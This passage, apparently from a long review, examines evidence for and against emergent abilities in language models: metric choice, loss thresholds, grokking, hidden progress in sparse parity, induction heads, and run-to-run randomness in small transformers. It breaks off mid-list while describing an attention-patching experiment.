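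Wei and colleagues also looked at three tasks under metrics that give partial credit, and the jumps remained. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because such metrics can still give a good answer a very low score. One of them, BLEU, compares runs of one to four words in the model's text with those in a reference text. Schaeffer and colleagues note that the score is zero if no four-word run matches, so even a perfect three-word answer scores zero. In their simulations, small changes in the error rate per token produced large changes in BLEU. Berti and colleagues cite a sudden rise in BLEU on French-to-English translation as a jump under a continuous metric, but the scoring could easily have produced that jump too.

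Berti and colleagues also object to the GPT-3 experiment on the grounds that token edit distance is a poor measure of arithmetic. The sum 4237 + 5487 is 9724, and a model that answers 2724 has only one wrong digit but is off by 7,000. The metric is therefore a poor way to judge how useful an answer is, but it still works as a sign of progress. Four random digits would match at least three of the correct ones only about once in 270 tries, so a model that often does this has learned part of the method.

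The other objection is that the graph meant to show the jump disappearing with more test questions uses a logarithmic scale. On that scale, a rise from 1% to 10% looks the same as a rise from 10% to 100%. On the longer answers, accuracy still rose from below 10% for the smaller models to nearly 100% for the largest. Berti and colleagues conclude that the jump has not disappeared.

The disagreement here is partly about terminology. The exact score did jump, as the Stanford team's own formula predicts. The extra questions showed that the smaller models had some ability, even though they had appeared to have none.

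Better evidence for real jumps comes from experiments that use loss throughout. Berti and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Gu and others, who mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text and trained models of different sizes on the mixture. Below a certain model size, or below a certain share of biographies, the models memorized almost none of the facts, even after seeing each one thousands of times. Above that threshold, they began to learn the facts. The transition was sharp even in the loss, so all-or-nothing scoring can't explain it. However, the facts were artificial, and memorizing biographies is very different from reasoning.

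By contrast, a large survey of real models found no sharp transition with size on any of twelve benchmarks. Berti and colleagues report that Sun and Wang (2025) analyzed the scores of 1,186 models on six of the benchmarks and 4,569 models on the other six, which were harder. But the models came from many developers who used different data and methods. If each family jumped at a different size, as GPT-3 and LaMDA did in arithmetic, the average over all of them would rise gradually. The study is therefore good evidence that there is no single size at which an ability appears in all models, but weaker evidence about whether scores jump within one family.

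### Thresholds in loss

GPT-3 learns arithmetic at 13 billion parameters and LaMDA at 68 billion, so perhaps size is the wrong thing to plot scores against. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, used the loss during training instead. Loss depends on both model size and the amount of data, so a small model that trains for longer can reach the same loss as a large one.

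Du and colleagues trained more than 30 models from scratch on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They trained three of these, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, on between 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens each. They saved copies about every 43 billion tokens and tested them on 12 benchmarks. Models of different sizes got about the same scores when they had the same loss.

On eight of the benchmarks, scores improved steadily as loss fell. On the other four, scores stayed at the level of guessing until loss fell to about 2.2, then began to rise. At a loss of 2.2, a model gives the correct next token a typical probability of about 11%. The four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, the grade-school math problems in GSM8K, and a Chinese translation of those problems. Another 28 smaller training runs, with at most 500 billion tokens each, ended with scores close to guessing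 on all four.

Du and colleagues then checked whether scoring could explain the threshold. On MMLU and C-Eval, they replaced accuracy with a continuous measure, the probability that the model gave to the right option. This probability also stayed flat until loss reached about 2.2.

Du and colleagues criticized the Brier score, which the Stanford team had used on LaMDA. On four-option questions whose right answers are spread evenly over the letters, a model that ignores the question and always answers A with full confidence gets a Brier score of 1.5, while one that ignores the question and gives each option 25% gets 0.75. Lower is better, so a family of models can improve from 1.5 to 0.75 just by becoming less confident. Only scores below 0.75 show any knowledge of the answers. Du and colleagues think that only the largest model did better than this kind of baseline on the LaMDA tasks, which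 would mean that the jump had been there all along. They had to guess how the Stanford team had scaled the scores, so this point is less certain than the rest.

The loss on right answers can mislead in the same way. Wei and colleagues found that as models grew, they often became better at predicting the text of both the right and the wrong options. Accuracy rose only once the losses on the two began to diverge. So a steady improvement in loss may mean that a model is getting better at predicting text that looks like an exam answer, without getting better at picking the correct one.

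Du and colleagues' results are the strongest challenge to the idea that scoring explains everything, but they support only half of the usual claim that new abilities appear unpredictably and suddenly. Performance stays flat up to a threshold and then "gradually climbs", so extending the flat part of the curve would not predict the improvement, even though the improvement is gradual. The survey by Berti and colleagues overstates these results by describing the improvement as abrupt.

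A loss of 2.2 also can't serve as a general warning threshold. Loss depends on the training text and on how the software splits it into tokens, so the same number means something different for another developer's models. Berti and colleagues cite later work in which two models had matching losses but very different abilities after the kind of text changed.

A model with few parameters is not necessarily weak. Du and colleagues mention that Meta's LLaMA-13B, with 13 billion parameters, can beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU despite using less computing power in training, because it trained on more text and its developers filtered the data better.

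### Did the models only learn from the examples in the prompt?

Another group of researchers asked whether the large models had new abilities. Few-shot prompts contain solved examples, and large models are good at in-context learning, which means picking up a pattern from examples. A model that correctly labels the social situations in a test might know about social situations, or it might just be continuing the pattern.

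Lu and others at the University of Bath and the Technical University of Darmstadt tested this by removing the examples. Berti and colleagues report that Lu's team ran four families of models (GPT-3, T5, LLaMA and Falcon) on 22 tasks. Without examples, the models did only slightly better than guessing on all but two tasks. One of the two tested knowledge of Hindu mythology, which a model can memorize, and the other tested the grammar of sentences with made-up words. Lu's team concluded that in-context learning, memory and skill with language account for what the models could do.

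In-context learning explains many of the early curves, but it needs explaining too, since nobody programmed it and it gets stronger with scale. It also counts as a useful ability, just as a person who can solve a new kind of puzzle after seeing two examples has a useful ability even if the examples were necessary. But one general skill may be easier to study and predict than 137 separate ones.

The University of Bath drew much bigger conclusions in its announcement *AI poses no existential threat to humanity* (2024), which said that language models were "inherently controllable, predictable and safe" and very unlikely to gain complex reasoning skills as they grew. The forecast about reasoning soon proved wrong. Bengio and colleagues report that by early 2026, leading systems had reached gold-medal performance on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Developers achieved this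 partly through new training methods, not just larger models, so the experiments may still be right about the models they covered. But tests of what those models could do without examples were not a sound basis for predicting what later systems could do. Iryna Gurevych, who led the research, was more careful in the same announcement, saying that the results did not mean AI was no threat at all.

### What the two sides concede

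The two sides disagree more in public than in their papers. In Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage*, Schaeffer said that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". His paper says that some claimed abilities appear to be mirages, and explicitly does not claim that language models can't have emergent abilities. It also says that some abilities might really appear abruptly, and that he and his coauthors could not test PaLM, Gopher or Chinchilla because those models were private.

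Wei accepts that some reported cases may be noise and that many scores hide steady progress. He says a smooth measure would be very significant if it could predict when the exact score will rise sharply, but when he wrote, he had seen no substantial evidence that one could.

More recent reviews take a position between these two views. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the choice of metric explains some but not all of the reported jumps, because researchers have also seen sharp changes in continuous measures and inside models during training. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends several checks before claiming emergence, including using a continuous score, separating easy questions from hard ones, varying the prompts and removing the solved examples. Few of the curves from 2022 had passed all of these checks.

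Bengio and colleagues, in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, leave the question open. They write that specific capabilities can emerge unpredictably even while overall performance improves steadily, and that researchers disagree about how unpredictable these leaps are. In their example, models became much better at adding large numbers when prompted to work step by step. That improvement was surprising, but it differs from the jumps in the curves because it came from a new way of prompting rather than a larger model.

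### Few sizes and one run of each

Much of the dispute is about the shape of curves with very few points. Wei and colleagues list eight sizes of GPT-3, but the largest is 13 times the size of the next. Gopher and Chinchilla had four sizes each. Gopher's sizes went from 7 billion parameters straight to 280 billion, and Chinchilla's from 7 billion to 70 billion. The rise on MMLU took place inside those gaps, so we can't tell from the published scores whether it was sudden or gradual.

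Wei agrees that nobody expects a model with 1,000,000 parameters to score at chance and one with 1,000,001 to score 90%. If models of enough different sizes were tested, the line would probably be continuous. He argues that the rise still can't be predicted from the flat part of the line before it. This is a fair defense of calling the jumps unpredictable, but it concedes much of the claim that they are sudden.

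Models in the same family also differed in how much text they were trained on. LaMDA's ability to do arithmetic appeared between the versions with 29 and 69 billion parameters (Wei and colleagues give the larger one as 68 billion elsewhere), but the larger version was trained on 292 billion tokens and the smaller on 132 billion. The largest Chinchilla was trained on nearly seven times as much text as the next largest. Wei and colleagues' main graphs account for this by plotting scores against the total computing power used in training. In a graph against size alone, gains from the extra text look like gains from the extra parameters.

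Some of the tests were also very short. The task on logical arguments, one of the six that Wei and colleagues examined most closely, had only 32 questions. On a test that short, luck alone commonly moves a score by about eight percentage points.

Finally, each point on these curves usually came from a single training run. Developers rarely train a very large model twice, because of the cost. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) used ten runs for each of five model sizes, but its largest model had only 410 million parameters. If luck in training affects whether a model learns a skill, then another run of the GPT-3 model with 13 billion parameters might have failed at arithmetic, and the jump would have appeared at 175 billion instead.

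## Training runs followed step by step: sudden skills and gradual changes inside

A graph of scores over a single training run can have many more points than a graph of scores against model size. Researchers can save a copy of the network every few steps, where a step is one small adjustment to the parameters, and test each copy.

This is easiest with very small networks. Saving and testing the copies takes little storage and computing time, and some tasks are small enough that researchers can test a network on every possible question. Researchers can also work out what a small network's parameters compute, then check whether a sudden rise in the score came with a sudden change inside.

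### Grokking

The best-known sudden rise involves clock arithmetic. On a 12-hour clock, five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock, so 9 + 5 = 2. Mathematicians call this addition modulo 12 and use the same idea with other numbers and operations. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer with about 400,000 parameters on tables of such calculations. Transformers are the type of network behind most language models.

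The main example used division modulo 97. The full table has 9,312 entries. The network trained on half of them and had to fill in the rest. Each number was given as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes between 4 and 6.

The network got nearly all the training entries right within 1,000 steps, evidently by memorizing them. It made almost no progress on the other half until about step 100,000, but by about step 1,000,000 it got nearly all of those right too. Power and colleagues named this "grokking", a science-fiction word for understanding something completely.

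The improvement in this run came late but fairly gradually, although people usually describe grokking as sudden. Power and colleagues plotted the training steps on a logarithmic scale, which squeezes the last 900,000 steps into a narrow strip. On a linear scale, the improvement would take up most of the graph.

The delay depends heavily on the amount of data. In another task, combining rearrangements of five objects, when the network trained on 25% to 30% of the table, removing one percentage point of the table increased the median time to generalize by 40% to 50%. With plenty of data, the delay mostly disappears and the two scores rise together. For one complicated formula, the network never generalized within the time allowed, even when it trained on 95% of the table.

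Grokking also occurs outside transformers and arithmetic. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found it in much simpler methods, including linear regression. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, deliberately produced it with images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic-type tasks. So the long delay before success seems to depend at least as much on how researchers set up the training as on the skill itself.

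### The algorithm that formed before the score rose

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what one of these networks was doing. They trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It memorized those pairs early and generalized after about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training examples).

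The network had learned to add by rotation. To add 9 and 5 on a 12-hour clock, turn the hand by 270° and then by another 150°. The total is 420°, which is a full turn plus 60°, so the hand points to two. The network stores each number as the sine and cosine of an angle and adds the angles with a formula from school trigonometry:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

To pick the answer, the model turns the hand back by each candidate and takes the cosine of the remaining angle. On the 12-hour clock, turning back two hours leaves 0°, which has a cosine of 1. Turning back three hours leaves −30°, which has a cosine of 0.87, so 2 scores higher than 3.

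With 113 positions on one circle, the right answer would score 1 and its neighbors 0.998, which is nearly a tie. The network avoids this by using five circles, on which adding 1 turns the hand by a different angle each time, from about 45° to 166°. The right answer scores 1 on every circle, for a total of 5. If the circles count equally, an answer that is off by one totals about −2.

Nobody programmed any trigonometry into the network. Nanda and colleagues confirmed that it relied on these circles by deleting parts of its calculation. The loss got much worse when they deleted any one of the five circles, and fell by 70% when they kept all five and deleted everything else.

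They could then go back through the saved copies and measure how much of this method each one already had. One measure, restricted loss, keeps only the contribution of the five circles, so it falls as the rotation method improves. The other, excluded loss, removes the five circles and tests the network on its training pairs. A network that has memorized those pairs doesn't need the circles, so excluded loss rises only when the network begins to rely on rotation. The run had three phases:

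- Up to epoch 1,400, the network memorized the training pairs and made no use of the circles.
- From epoch 1,400 to 9,400, the rotation method formed. Restricted loss began to fall and excluded loss rose, while the ordinary loss stayed flat on both training and test pairs.
- From epoch 9,400 to 14,000, the network shed its memorized answers, and the test loss suddenly dropped.

The test score showed no visible change for 8,000 epochs, while the network was building the method it would later use. Presumably the rotation method was outweighed on new pairs until training removed the memorized answers.

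Nanda and colleagues attribute the last phase to weight decay, a training rule that constantly shrinks the parameters. Memorizing thousands of separate answers takes larger parameters than using one method that works for all of them, so weight decay pushes the network toward the single method. Their networks did not grok without weight decay or some similar restraint. But Power and colleagues used no weight decay in their most famous run, so weight decay can't be the only cause.

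The two measures can also be calculated only in hindsight, because they depend on which five circles the finished network uses. Nanda and colleagues say they could not have predicted when the score would rise. Other networks may not use the same circuit, meaning the internal machinery that does the calculation. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which different training settings produced different circuits for the same task. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) explains how the circles arise from random starting parameters through what it calls a "lottery ticket" mechanism.

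### Sparse parity: progress that the score cannot show

*Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a network stumbles on the right method after a long random search. It used a task called sparse parity, in which the network sees a row of bits (0s and 1s) and has to tell whether the number of 1s in certain secret positions is odd or even.

Suppose there are six bits and the secret positions are the second and the fifth. The row 010110 has a 1 in both, so the answer is "even". Changing the fourth bit makes no difference, but changing the fifth makes the answer "odd".

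A partly right guess about the positions doesn't help. Someone who checks only the second and fourth bits will be right half the time, no better than a coin toss. The task therefore resembles a plan that is graded only pass or fail, at the end. With three secret positions among 50 bits, there are 19,600 possible sets.

Barak and colleagues trained many kinds of networks on random rows. For most of them, the error stayed close to 50% for a long time and then fell quickly to zero. The timing doesn't fit a lucky find, even though the sudden drop looks like one, because a random search sometimes succeeds right away. If a program guessed one of the 19,600 sets at each step, about 51 runs in a million would succeed on the first guess. Barak and colleagues ran a small version of the task a million times, and no run finished early.

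The networks were making steady progress during the plateau. The parameters connected to the secret bits moved further and further from their starting values, while the error barely changed. Each training step uses the average effect of many examples, which pushes the secret bits' parameters slightly differently from the rest. The difference is too small at first to affect the answers, but it builds up over many steps. For one idealized type of network, Barak and colleagues proved that the error is at least 49% for nearly all of the training time.

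This is what they mean by hidden progress, and Windows on Theory cites it alongside the example of the hurdle jumper.

The result also helps explain how a simple system can find something that blind guessing rarely would. Training gives the network a little feedback at every step, even when its score gives none. But the training time needed grows steeply with the number of secret positions.

### Induction heads: a sudden skill in language models

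Arithmetic tables and secret bits are artificial tasks, but language models also go through at least one abrupt change early in training. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studied this change in 34 transformers of different sizes.

The change involves attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Two of them, in different layers, can work together to continue a pattern:

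1. The first head labels each token with the token that came before it.
2. The second head, called an induction head, finds an earlier token whose label matches the current token. It then makes that earlier token more likely to come next.

For example, the first paragraph of *Harry Potter* contains "Mrs Dursley" twice and then "Mrs" a third time. The first head has marked the "D" of "Dursley" as coming after "Mrs", so the induction head finds that "D" and predicts another. This also works on names that weren't in the training data, and even on random strings of tokens, because it depends only on the repetition.

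In this case the prediction was wrong, because the next word was "Potter". When the induction heads formed, the model's loss went up on that word and down on the end of "Dursleys", so a new skill can make a model worse at some things.

Olsson and colleagues measured how much models benefit from earlier text by comparing their loss on the 500th token of a passage with their loss on the 50th. Early in training, the probability a model typically gave the right token was at most about 1.16 times as high at the 500th token as at the 50th. Between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, this ratio rose to about 1.5, then stayed there. Induction heads formed in the same period, and the overall loss curve had a visible bump. Most new skills affect too few tokens to show up in that curve.

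The match in timing could be a coincidence or have a hidden common cause, so Olsson and colleagues also tested the link by changing the models. Models with only one layer normally show no such change, because the skill needs two heads in sequence. When they altered the design so that a single head could do both jobs, one-layer models acquired the skill, and larger models acquired it earlier. In small models made up only of attention layers, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all the benefit the models got from earlier text.

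For large models, the evidence is only correlational, and Olsson and colleagues had about 15 saved copies of each model. The change was sudden relative to the whole of a large model's training, taking 1% to 2% of it, but during that time the model read as much text as it had in all its training before the change.

Induction heads may help explain some of the jumps in few-shot test scores, because a model that can continue a pattern can use the solved examples in its prompt. But the skill does not require a large model. It appeared in models with two layers, and the benefit from earlier text was about the same across many model sizes.

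In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) worked out how long the skill should take to appear in a simplified transformer. The time grows with the square of the text's length, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the time.

### How many small jumps make a smooth curve

The overall loss usually falls smoothly, even though skills that arrive abruptly might be expected to make it fall in steps. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) offer an explanation in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*. They suppose that a network's knowledge consists of separate pieces, called quanta, each of which the network either has or lacks. Some quanta are useful all the time and others hardly ever, and networks learn the most useful ones first.

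Suppose the most useful skill is needed for 61% of predictions, the second for a quarter as many, the third for a ninth as many, and so on. The tenth is then needed for 0.6% of predictions and the hundredth for 0.006%. A network that has learned the first ten skills still lacks the skill it needs for about 5.8% of predictions, and one that has learned the first hundred lacks it for about 0.6%. Learning the hundredth skill takes the network from failure to success on the predictions that need it, but raises its average success rate across all predictions by 0.006 percentage points, which is too little to notice on a graph.

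More generally, if the probability of needing the kth skill is proportional to k^−(α+1), the loss that remains after a model learns n skills is proportional to n^−α. This is a power law, which is also what researchers see when they plot loss against model size. For the Pythia models, Michaud and colleagues measured an α of about 0.083, which means that a model with ten times as many parameters has about 17% less loss.

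They tested the idea on a mixture of 500 sparse parity tasks, each with its own three secret positions among 100 bits. Extra bits identified the task. The tasks differed in frequency, with the tenth appearing about 25 times less often than the first. On each task, the loss stayed flat and then dropped. The drops came at different times, roughly from the most frequent task to the least, and the average loss fell smoothly.

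In an experiment from *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, a one-layer transformer had to produce 16 bits, each of which depended on three of 16 input bits. The overall loss fell in visible jumps, and each jump came when the network learned the rule for one output bit. The jumps did not blur together because there were few rules and all were equally common.

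The model could also explain why some test scores jump with size and others rise steadily. A score will jump if the test depends on a single skill, or on several that arrive at about the same time, and will rise steadily if the test depends on many skills that arrive at different times.

It is much less certain that real language models work this way. Michaud and colleagues looked at how well Pythia models of different sizes predicted individual tokens. For some tokens, the loss dropped at one particular size, but for most it fell across several. The theory can account for this if most tokens depend on many skills. That makes it hard to refute, since a curve of any smoothness fits if enough skills contribute. Michaud and colleagues admit that it might be simpler to treat learning as smooth at every level. They also had only one run for each size, so some of the sharp drops could be noise.

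The theory also treats skills as independent, although some skills surely build on others. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) compares this theory with a "domino" model, in which a system starts learning the next skill when it finishes one. It finds that the quantization model usually underestimates how fast loss falls as training continues.

Other researchers have looked for hidden jumps by splitting up the loss. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) found clear jumps on short phrases in a version of BERT, a language model that fills in missing words, while the overall loss fell smoothly. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) groups examples whose losses change at the same time, and concludes that a model has many breakthroughs hidden by the average loss. Losses that fall together are good evidence of a shared skill. But splitting a noisy curve in enough ways will also produce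 some sharp drops by chance, so repeated runs would strengthen the evidence.

### Small models trained on ordinary text

Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, looked for similar jumps in what a small language model writes. They trained a model with 3.6 million parameters to write like Shakespeare, one character at a time. They ran the training five times with different seeds and sampled text throughout.

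At first the model wrote mostly single letters and fragments. Around epochs 230 to 250, the average length of its correct words began to climb steeply, from about 1.5 characters to about 2.5, but the loss showed no jump. The variety of its misspelled words peaked and then fell sharply. For "you", the model first wrote mainly "y", then for a while "yo", and then the whole word.

Hong and Hong argue that the choice of metric can't explain these changes, because they used continuous measures such as average word length. But they calculated those measures from text in which the model normally wrote only its most likely character at each step. If "o" goes from slightly less likely than a space to slightly more likely after "y", the text switches from "y" to "yo" even though the probabilities have hardly moved. Even the continuous measures therefore depend on all-or-nothing choices. Checking the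 probabilities of whole words would show how much of the jump remains. The period of change also looks longer than 20 epochs, since the number of different correct words grew fastest between epochs 250 and 400.

In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) looked for grokking in models with 35 to 130 million parameters trained on web text. Ordinary grokking is hard to define for language models because, as *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) points out, they are usually trained on each text only about once. There is no fixed set of examples for them to memorize and no matching held-out set to test them on.

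Muckatira and colleagues created a substitute test from pairs of sentences such as "Raymond is selling this sketch" and "Raymond is selling this sketches". A model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability. The researchers then separated the pairs whose key phrase, such as "this sketch", had appeared in the training text from the pairs whose phrase had not.

For five types of grammar, the models generally reached 80% accuracy on familiar phrases before unfamiliar ones. In the 60-million-parameter model, the delay was 100 to 900 steps. In most cases, the gap in probability between the right and wrong sentences grew over the same period, so all-or-nothing scoring does not explain the improvement. The overall training loss fell smoothly throughout.

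This effect is much milder than classic grokking, with a delay of hundreds of steps instead of hundreds of thousands. It may also have a simpler cause, since phrases that appear in the training text tend to contain common words, which models learn sooner anyway. Muckatira and colleagues compared their split with random ones of the same size, but a random split does not separate common words from rare ones. They also chose types of grammar that the models learned neither too early nor too late, and dropped a sixth type that showed no delay, so the results show that such delays occur but not how common they are.

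Larger models have also changed abruptly inside. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) examined 19 saved copies of a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters. Two measures of how information moves through its layers jumped between steps 256 and 512, while a third changed without a jump. The saved copies are too far apart to show whether the jump took ten steps or 250.

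### From toy networks to large models

Researchers choose toy tasks partly because they produce clean jumps in performance. In modular addition and sparse parity, each problem has one right answer, there is no partial credit, and one method solves every case. None of this is true of writing an essay or planning a project. Large models also contain many circuits that may overlap, and Nanda and colleagues needed a lot of manual work to understand just one circuit. We therefore can't infer from toy tasks how often abilities arrive suddenly in large models.

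These training runs can disprove general claims, since that takes only one counterexample. Nanda's and Barak's networks show that a network can keep learning while its score is flat, and that a sudden rise can come from gradual internal changes rather than luck. The induction heads matter because researchers first found the mechanism in tiny models and then saw signs of it in much larger ones.

The term "phase transition" can make the evidence sound stronger than it is. In physics, it has an exact meaning that strictly applies only to infinitely large systems. *Attention Head Specialization* (2026) identifies such transitions in simplified mathematical models and argues that BERT's abrupt changes probably reflect something similar. It acknowledges that experiments on finite networks can't prove this. *Understanding AI from the Inside* uses the term loosely for any qualitative shift, and notes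 that changes in a model's behavior and internals need not happen together or be equally abrupt.

That mismatch matters to developers who test a model partway through training to decide whether it is safe to continue. *Understanding AI from the Inside* warns that such tests offer limited assurance about the finished model. If Nanda and colleagues had tested their network on new sums at epoch 9,000, it would have seemed able only to memorize, even though it had already formed most of the method that would let it answer nearly all new sums 5,000 epochs later.

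## The same small model trained many times: ability as a matter of luck

A developer who trains a network twice with the same data and settings but a different random seed gets two different networks. They usually do about equally well on problems like those in the training data. On harder problems, one may have a skill that the other lacks completely.

### Hundreds of runs at each size

In *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained small transformers hundreds of times at each size to see how often this happens. They later expanded the work as *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*.

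One task was counting, where a network given 5 and 9 had to write 5, 6, 7, 8, 9. The training lists had at most 30 numbers, and the test lists had 60. The other task was adding long numbers, with up to 35 digits in training and 40 in the test. To make addition easier, the network wrote the answer from the last digit to the first, as people do on paper, and a label marked each digit's place.

The researchers used 250 seeds per size for counting and 200 for addition. This many runs was feasible because an addition run took at most six hours on one graphics processor.

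At many sizes, runs got either most of the longer problems right or almost none, with few in between. Statisticians call this a bimodal distribution. On addition, the share of successful runs rose fairly smoothly as the networks grew, but the most common score jumped.

To see how both can be true, suppose researchers train a model 100 times at each of five sizes, and every run scores either 0% or 100%.

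| Size | Successful runs | Mean score | Most common score (mode) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 20 | 20% | 0% |
| 3 | 40 | 40% | 0% |
| 4 | 60 | 60% | 100% |
| 5 | 80 | 80% | 100% |

The mean rises in equal steps. The mode jumps from 0% to 100% between the third and fourth sizes, even though the number of successful runs grows by 20, the same increase as in earlier steps.

In this example, 58% of developers who trained only one run per size would see a single jump from 0% to 100%, though not all at the same model size. Another 4% would never see the ability. The remaining 39% would see it appear at one size and disappear at a larger one.

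Zhao and colleagues found real curves that differed this much. For each seed number, they compared the counting network's scores across all its sizes, then picked the curve with the sharpest jump and the one closest to a straight line. The two curves look like evidence for opposite theories of emergence, but they come from the same experiment. Because they are the extremes among 250 seeds, they show how much luck can change a curve's shape, but not how much it usually does.

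### The smallest size that ever succeeds

When the addition networks had six layers with one attention head each, every run failed on the longer sums, but with two heads per layer, some runs succeeded. Zhao and colleagues interpret this as the minimum capacity for the task. The typical run began to succeed only in wider networks.

The researchers compared whole sets of runs using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much of one histogram has to be moved, and how far, to turn it into another. The distance from the largest networks' results dropped sharply at the minimum capacity, then shrank gradually, even at the size where the mode jumped. So there was a real threshold, but a researcher with one run per size would probably have placed it too high.

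The minimum is an estimate, because even if all 200 runs fail, the true success rate may not be zero. The rule of three only puts it below about 1.5%. The paper is also inconsistent about how many layers addition needs. The main text gives a minimum of three, but an appendix lists two-layer networks among those with the clearest split between success and failure.

On counting, every one-layer network failed at length 60, whatever its width, although they were nearly perfect up to length 30. With two layers, about three-quarters succeeded at length 60. The typical run therefore succeeded at the smallest depth where any run did, and a single run at each depth would usually have identified that depth. The gap between the smallest size that can succeed and the size that typically does thus depends on the task and on how the network is enlarged.

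As the counting networks got wider, the share of runs that learned to count past the training length fell over a middle range and then recovered. Average performance got worse over that range because fewer runs succeeded, even though the successful ones kept improving throughout.

### Checking the split with a continuous measure

These scores counted only completely correct answers, the kind of scoring that produces apparent jumps according to the "mirage" argument. Zhao and colleagues therefore also recorded the lowest probability that a network gave to any correct token in an answer, averaged over many problems. They chose the lowest because mistakes are rare, and averaging across digits would make a network that gets one digit in 40 wrong look almost perfect.

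The two groups remained, especially on addition. On counting, the failures were more spread out. All-or-nothing scoring therefore can't explain the split on addition.

The measure is still harsh, though. A network that handles 39 digits well but is hopeless at the fortieth scores nearly the same as one that is hopeless at all 40. Some of the failures may have been much closer to success than they appear in the histograms.

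### Runs that learned the wrong rule

A failed run may also have learned a different rule. In one experiment in the expanded paper, small transformers turned statements into questions. The correct English rule moves the main auxiliary verb to the front, so "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" becomes "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" A simpler but wrong rule moves the first auxiliary in the sentence and produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?"

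Every question in the training data fitted both rules. Other training sentences, which the network only had to copy, contained hints about sentence structure. Zhao and colleagues varied the share of these copied sentences that favored the correct rule and trained the network 80 times on each mixture. When 10% of them favored the correct rule, some runs scored 0% on questions that distinguish the rules, while others scored between 80% and 100%. Even when all of them favored the correct rule, some runs still learned the wrong one.

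Networks with three layers mostly scored around 70%, because they followed neither rule consistently. Most networks with six layers scored 100% by consistently following the right rule, but a few scored 0% because they consistently followed the wrong one. Testing them on questions like those in training would not have revealed this difference, because both rules give the right answers to those questions.

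### A larger language model with a partly random start

To see whether the same happens in more realistic models, Zhao and colleagues used the 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameter versions of Qwen2.5, a family of language models from the Chinese company Alibaba. They replaced the weights in each model's last attention layer and output layer with random numbers, then trained the whole model further on a mixture of news articles and multiple-choice questions. They tested it on MMLU, the exam benchmark on which several large models had shown a jump. They repeated this with up to 80 random replacements for the smaller model and 20 for the larger one, and varied the share of multiple-choice questions in the mixture.

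With 10% exam questions, the smaller model's scores fell into separate groups. Loss on the right answers also fell into groups, including some among the poor performers that accuracy had hidden. This is the opposite of what the mirage argument would suggest. The models' overall training losses formed a single smooth hump, so a developer who watched only those would not have noticed any difference between the successes and the failures.

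But the split is probably weak evidence of differences in knowledge of law or medicine. To do well on MMLU, a model has to know the subject and also answer by choosing a letter. Zhao and colleagues attribute the jumps on this benchmark to the second skill. Their models also kept most of what Qwen had learned, since only the last layers were random. The runs probably differed by luck in how well they learned to turn that knowledge into a letter. Also, 20 runs is a small sample for identifying several groups by eye.

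But a model that cannot answer in the right format still fails the exam. If another run of the same training learns the format, the resulting model may appear to have learned 57 subjects at once.

### The same skill at different times, or never

Those experiments compared finished models. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, also looked at when each run acquired a skill. They used Pythia language models with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, with ten seeds per size, all trained on ordinary text for 143,000 steps.

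They tested four simple skills:

- Copying: the prompt contains a string, then the same string without its last token, which the model has to supply.
- Repetition: the model has to finish a word that appeared earlier in the prompt.
- Pattern completion: the model has to continue a numbered list.
- Indirect objects: after a sentence in which John gives something away, the model has to name Mary as the recipient rather than John.

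A model passed if it gave the right next token the highest probability. On copying, some of the smaller models never passed, and the others first passed at widely different points in training. All ten models with 160 million parameters and all ten with 410 million passed by the end. On all four skills, larger models succeeded earlier on average. Most runs at around 124 million parameters still lacked the indirect-object skill.

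The probability of the right token also jumped from very low in one saved copy to much higher in the next. But for most of training, the saved copies are 1,000 steps (about two billion tokens) apart, so the rise may have been more gradual than it looks.

A greater weakness is that each skill was tested with a single prompt. When Baherwani and colleagues tried several copying prompts, the same model learned to answer them at different times. Their analysis of the largest models includes only seven of the ten seeds, because it leaves out models that failed any of the copying prompts. So "all ten passed" means that all ten could copy one particular string. Some of the apparent luck in acquiring a skill may come from the researchers' choice of prompt.

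### Copying attention patterns into an earlier model

Baherwani and colleagues wanted to know what a model lacks just before it acquires a skill. They suspected the attention patterns, which determine how much information each head brings to a token from every earlier token. They tested this by patching, which means replacing part of one model's calculation with the corresponding part from another:

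1. They found the first saved copy of a model that passed the test, and the copy saved just before it, which failed.
2. They ran the prompt through the later copy and recorded the pattern of every attention head.
3. They ran the same prompt through the earlier copy with one head's pattern replaced, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. They repeated this for each head.
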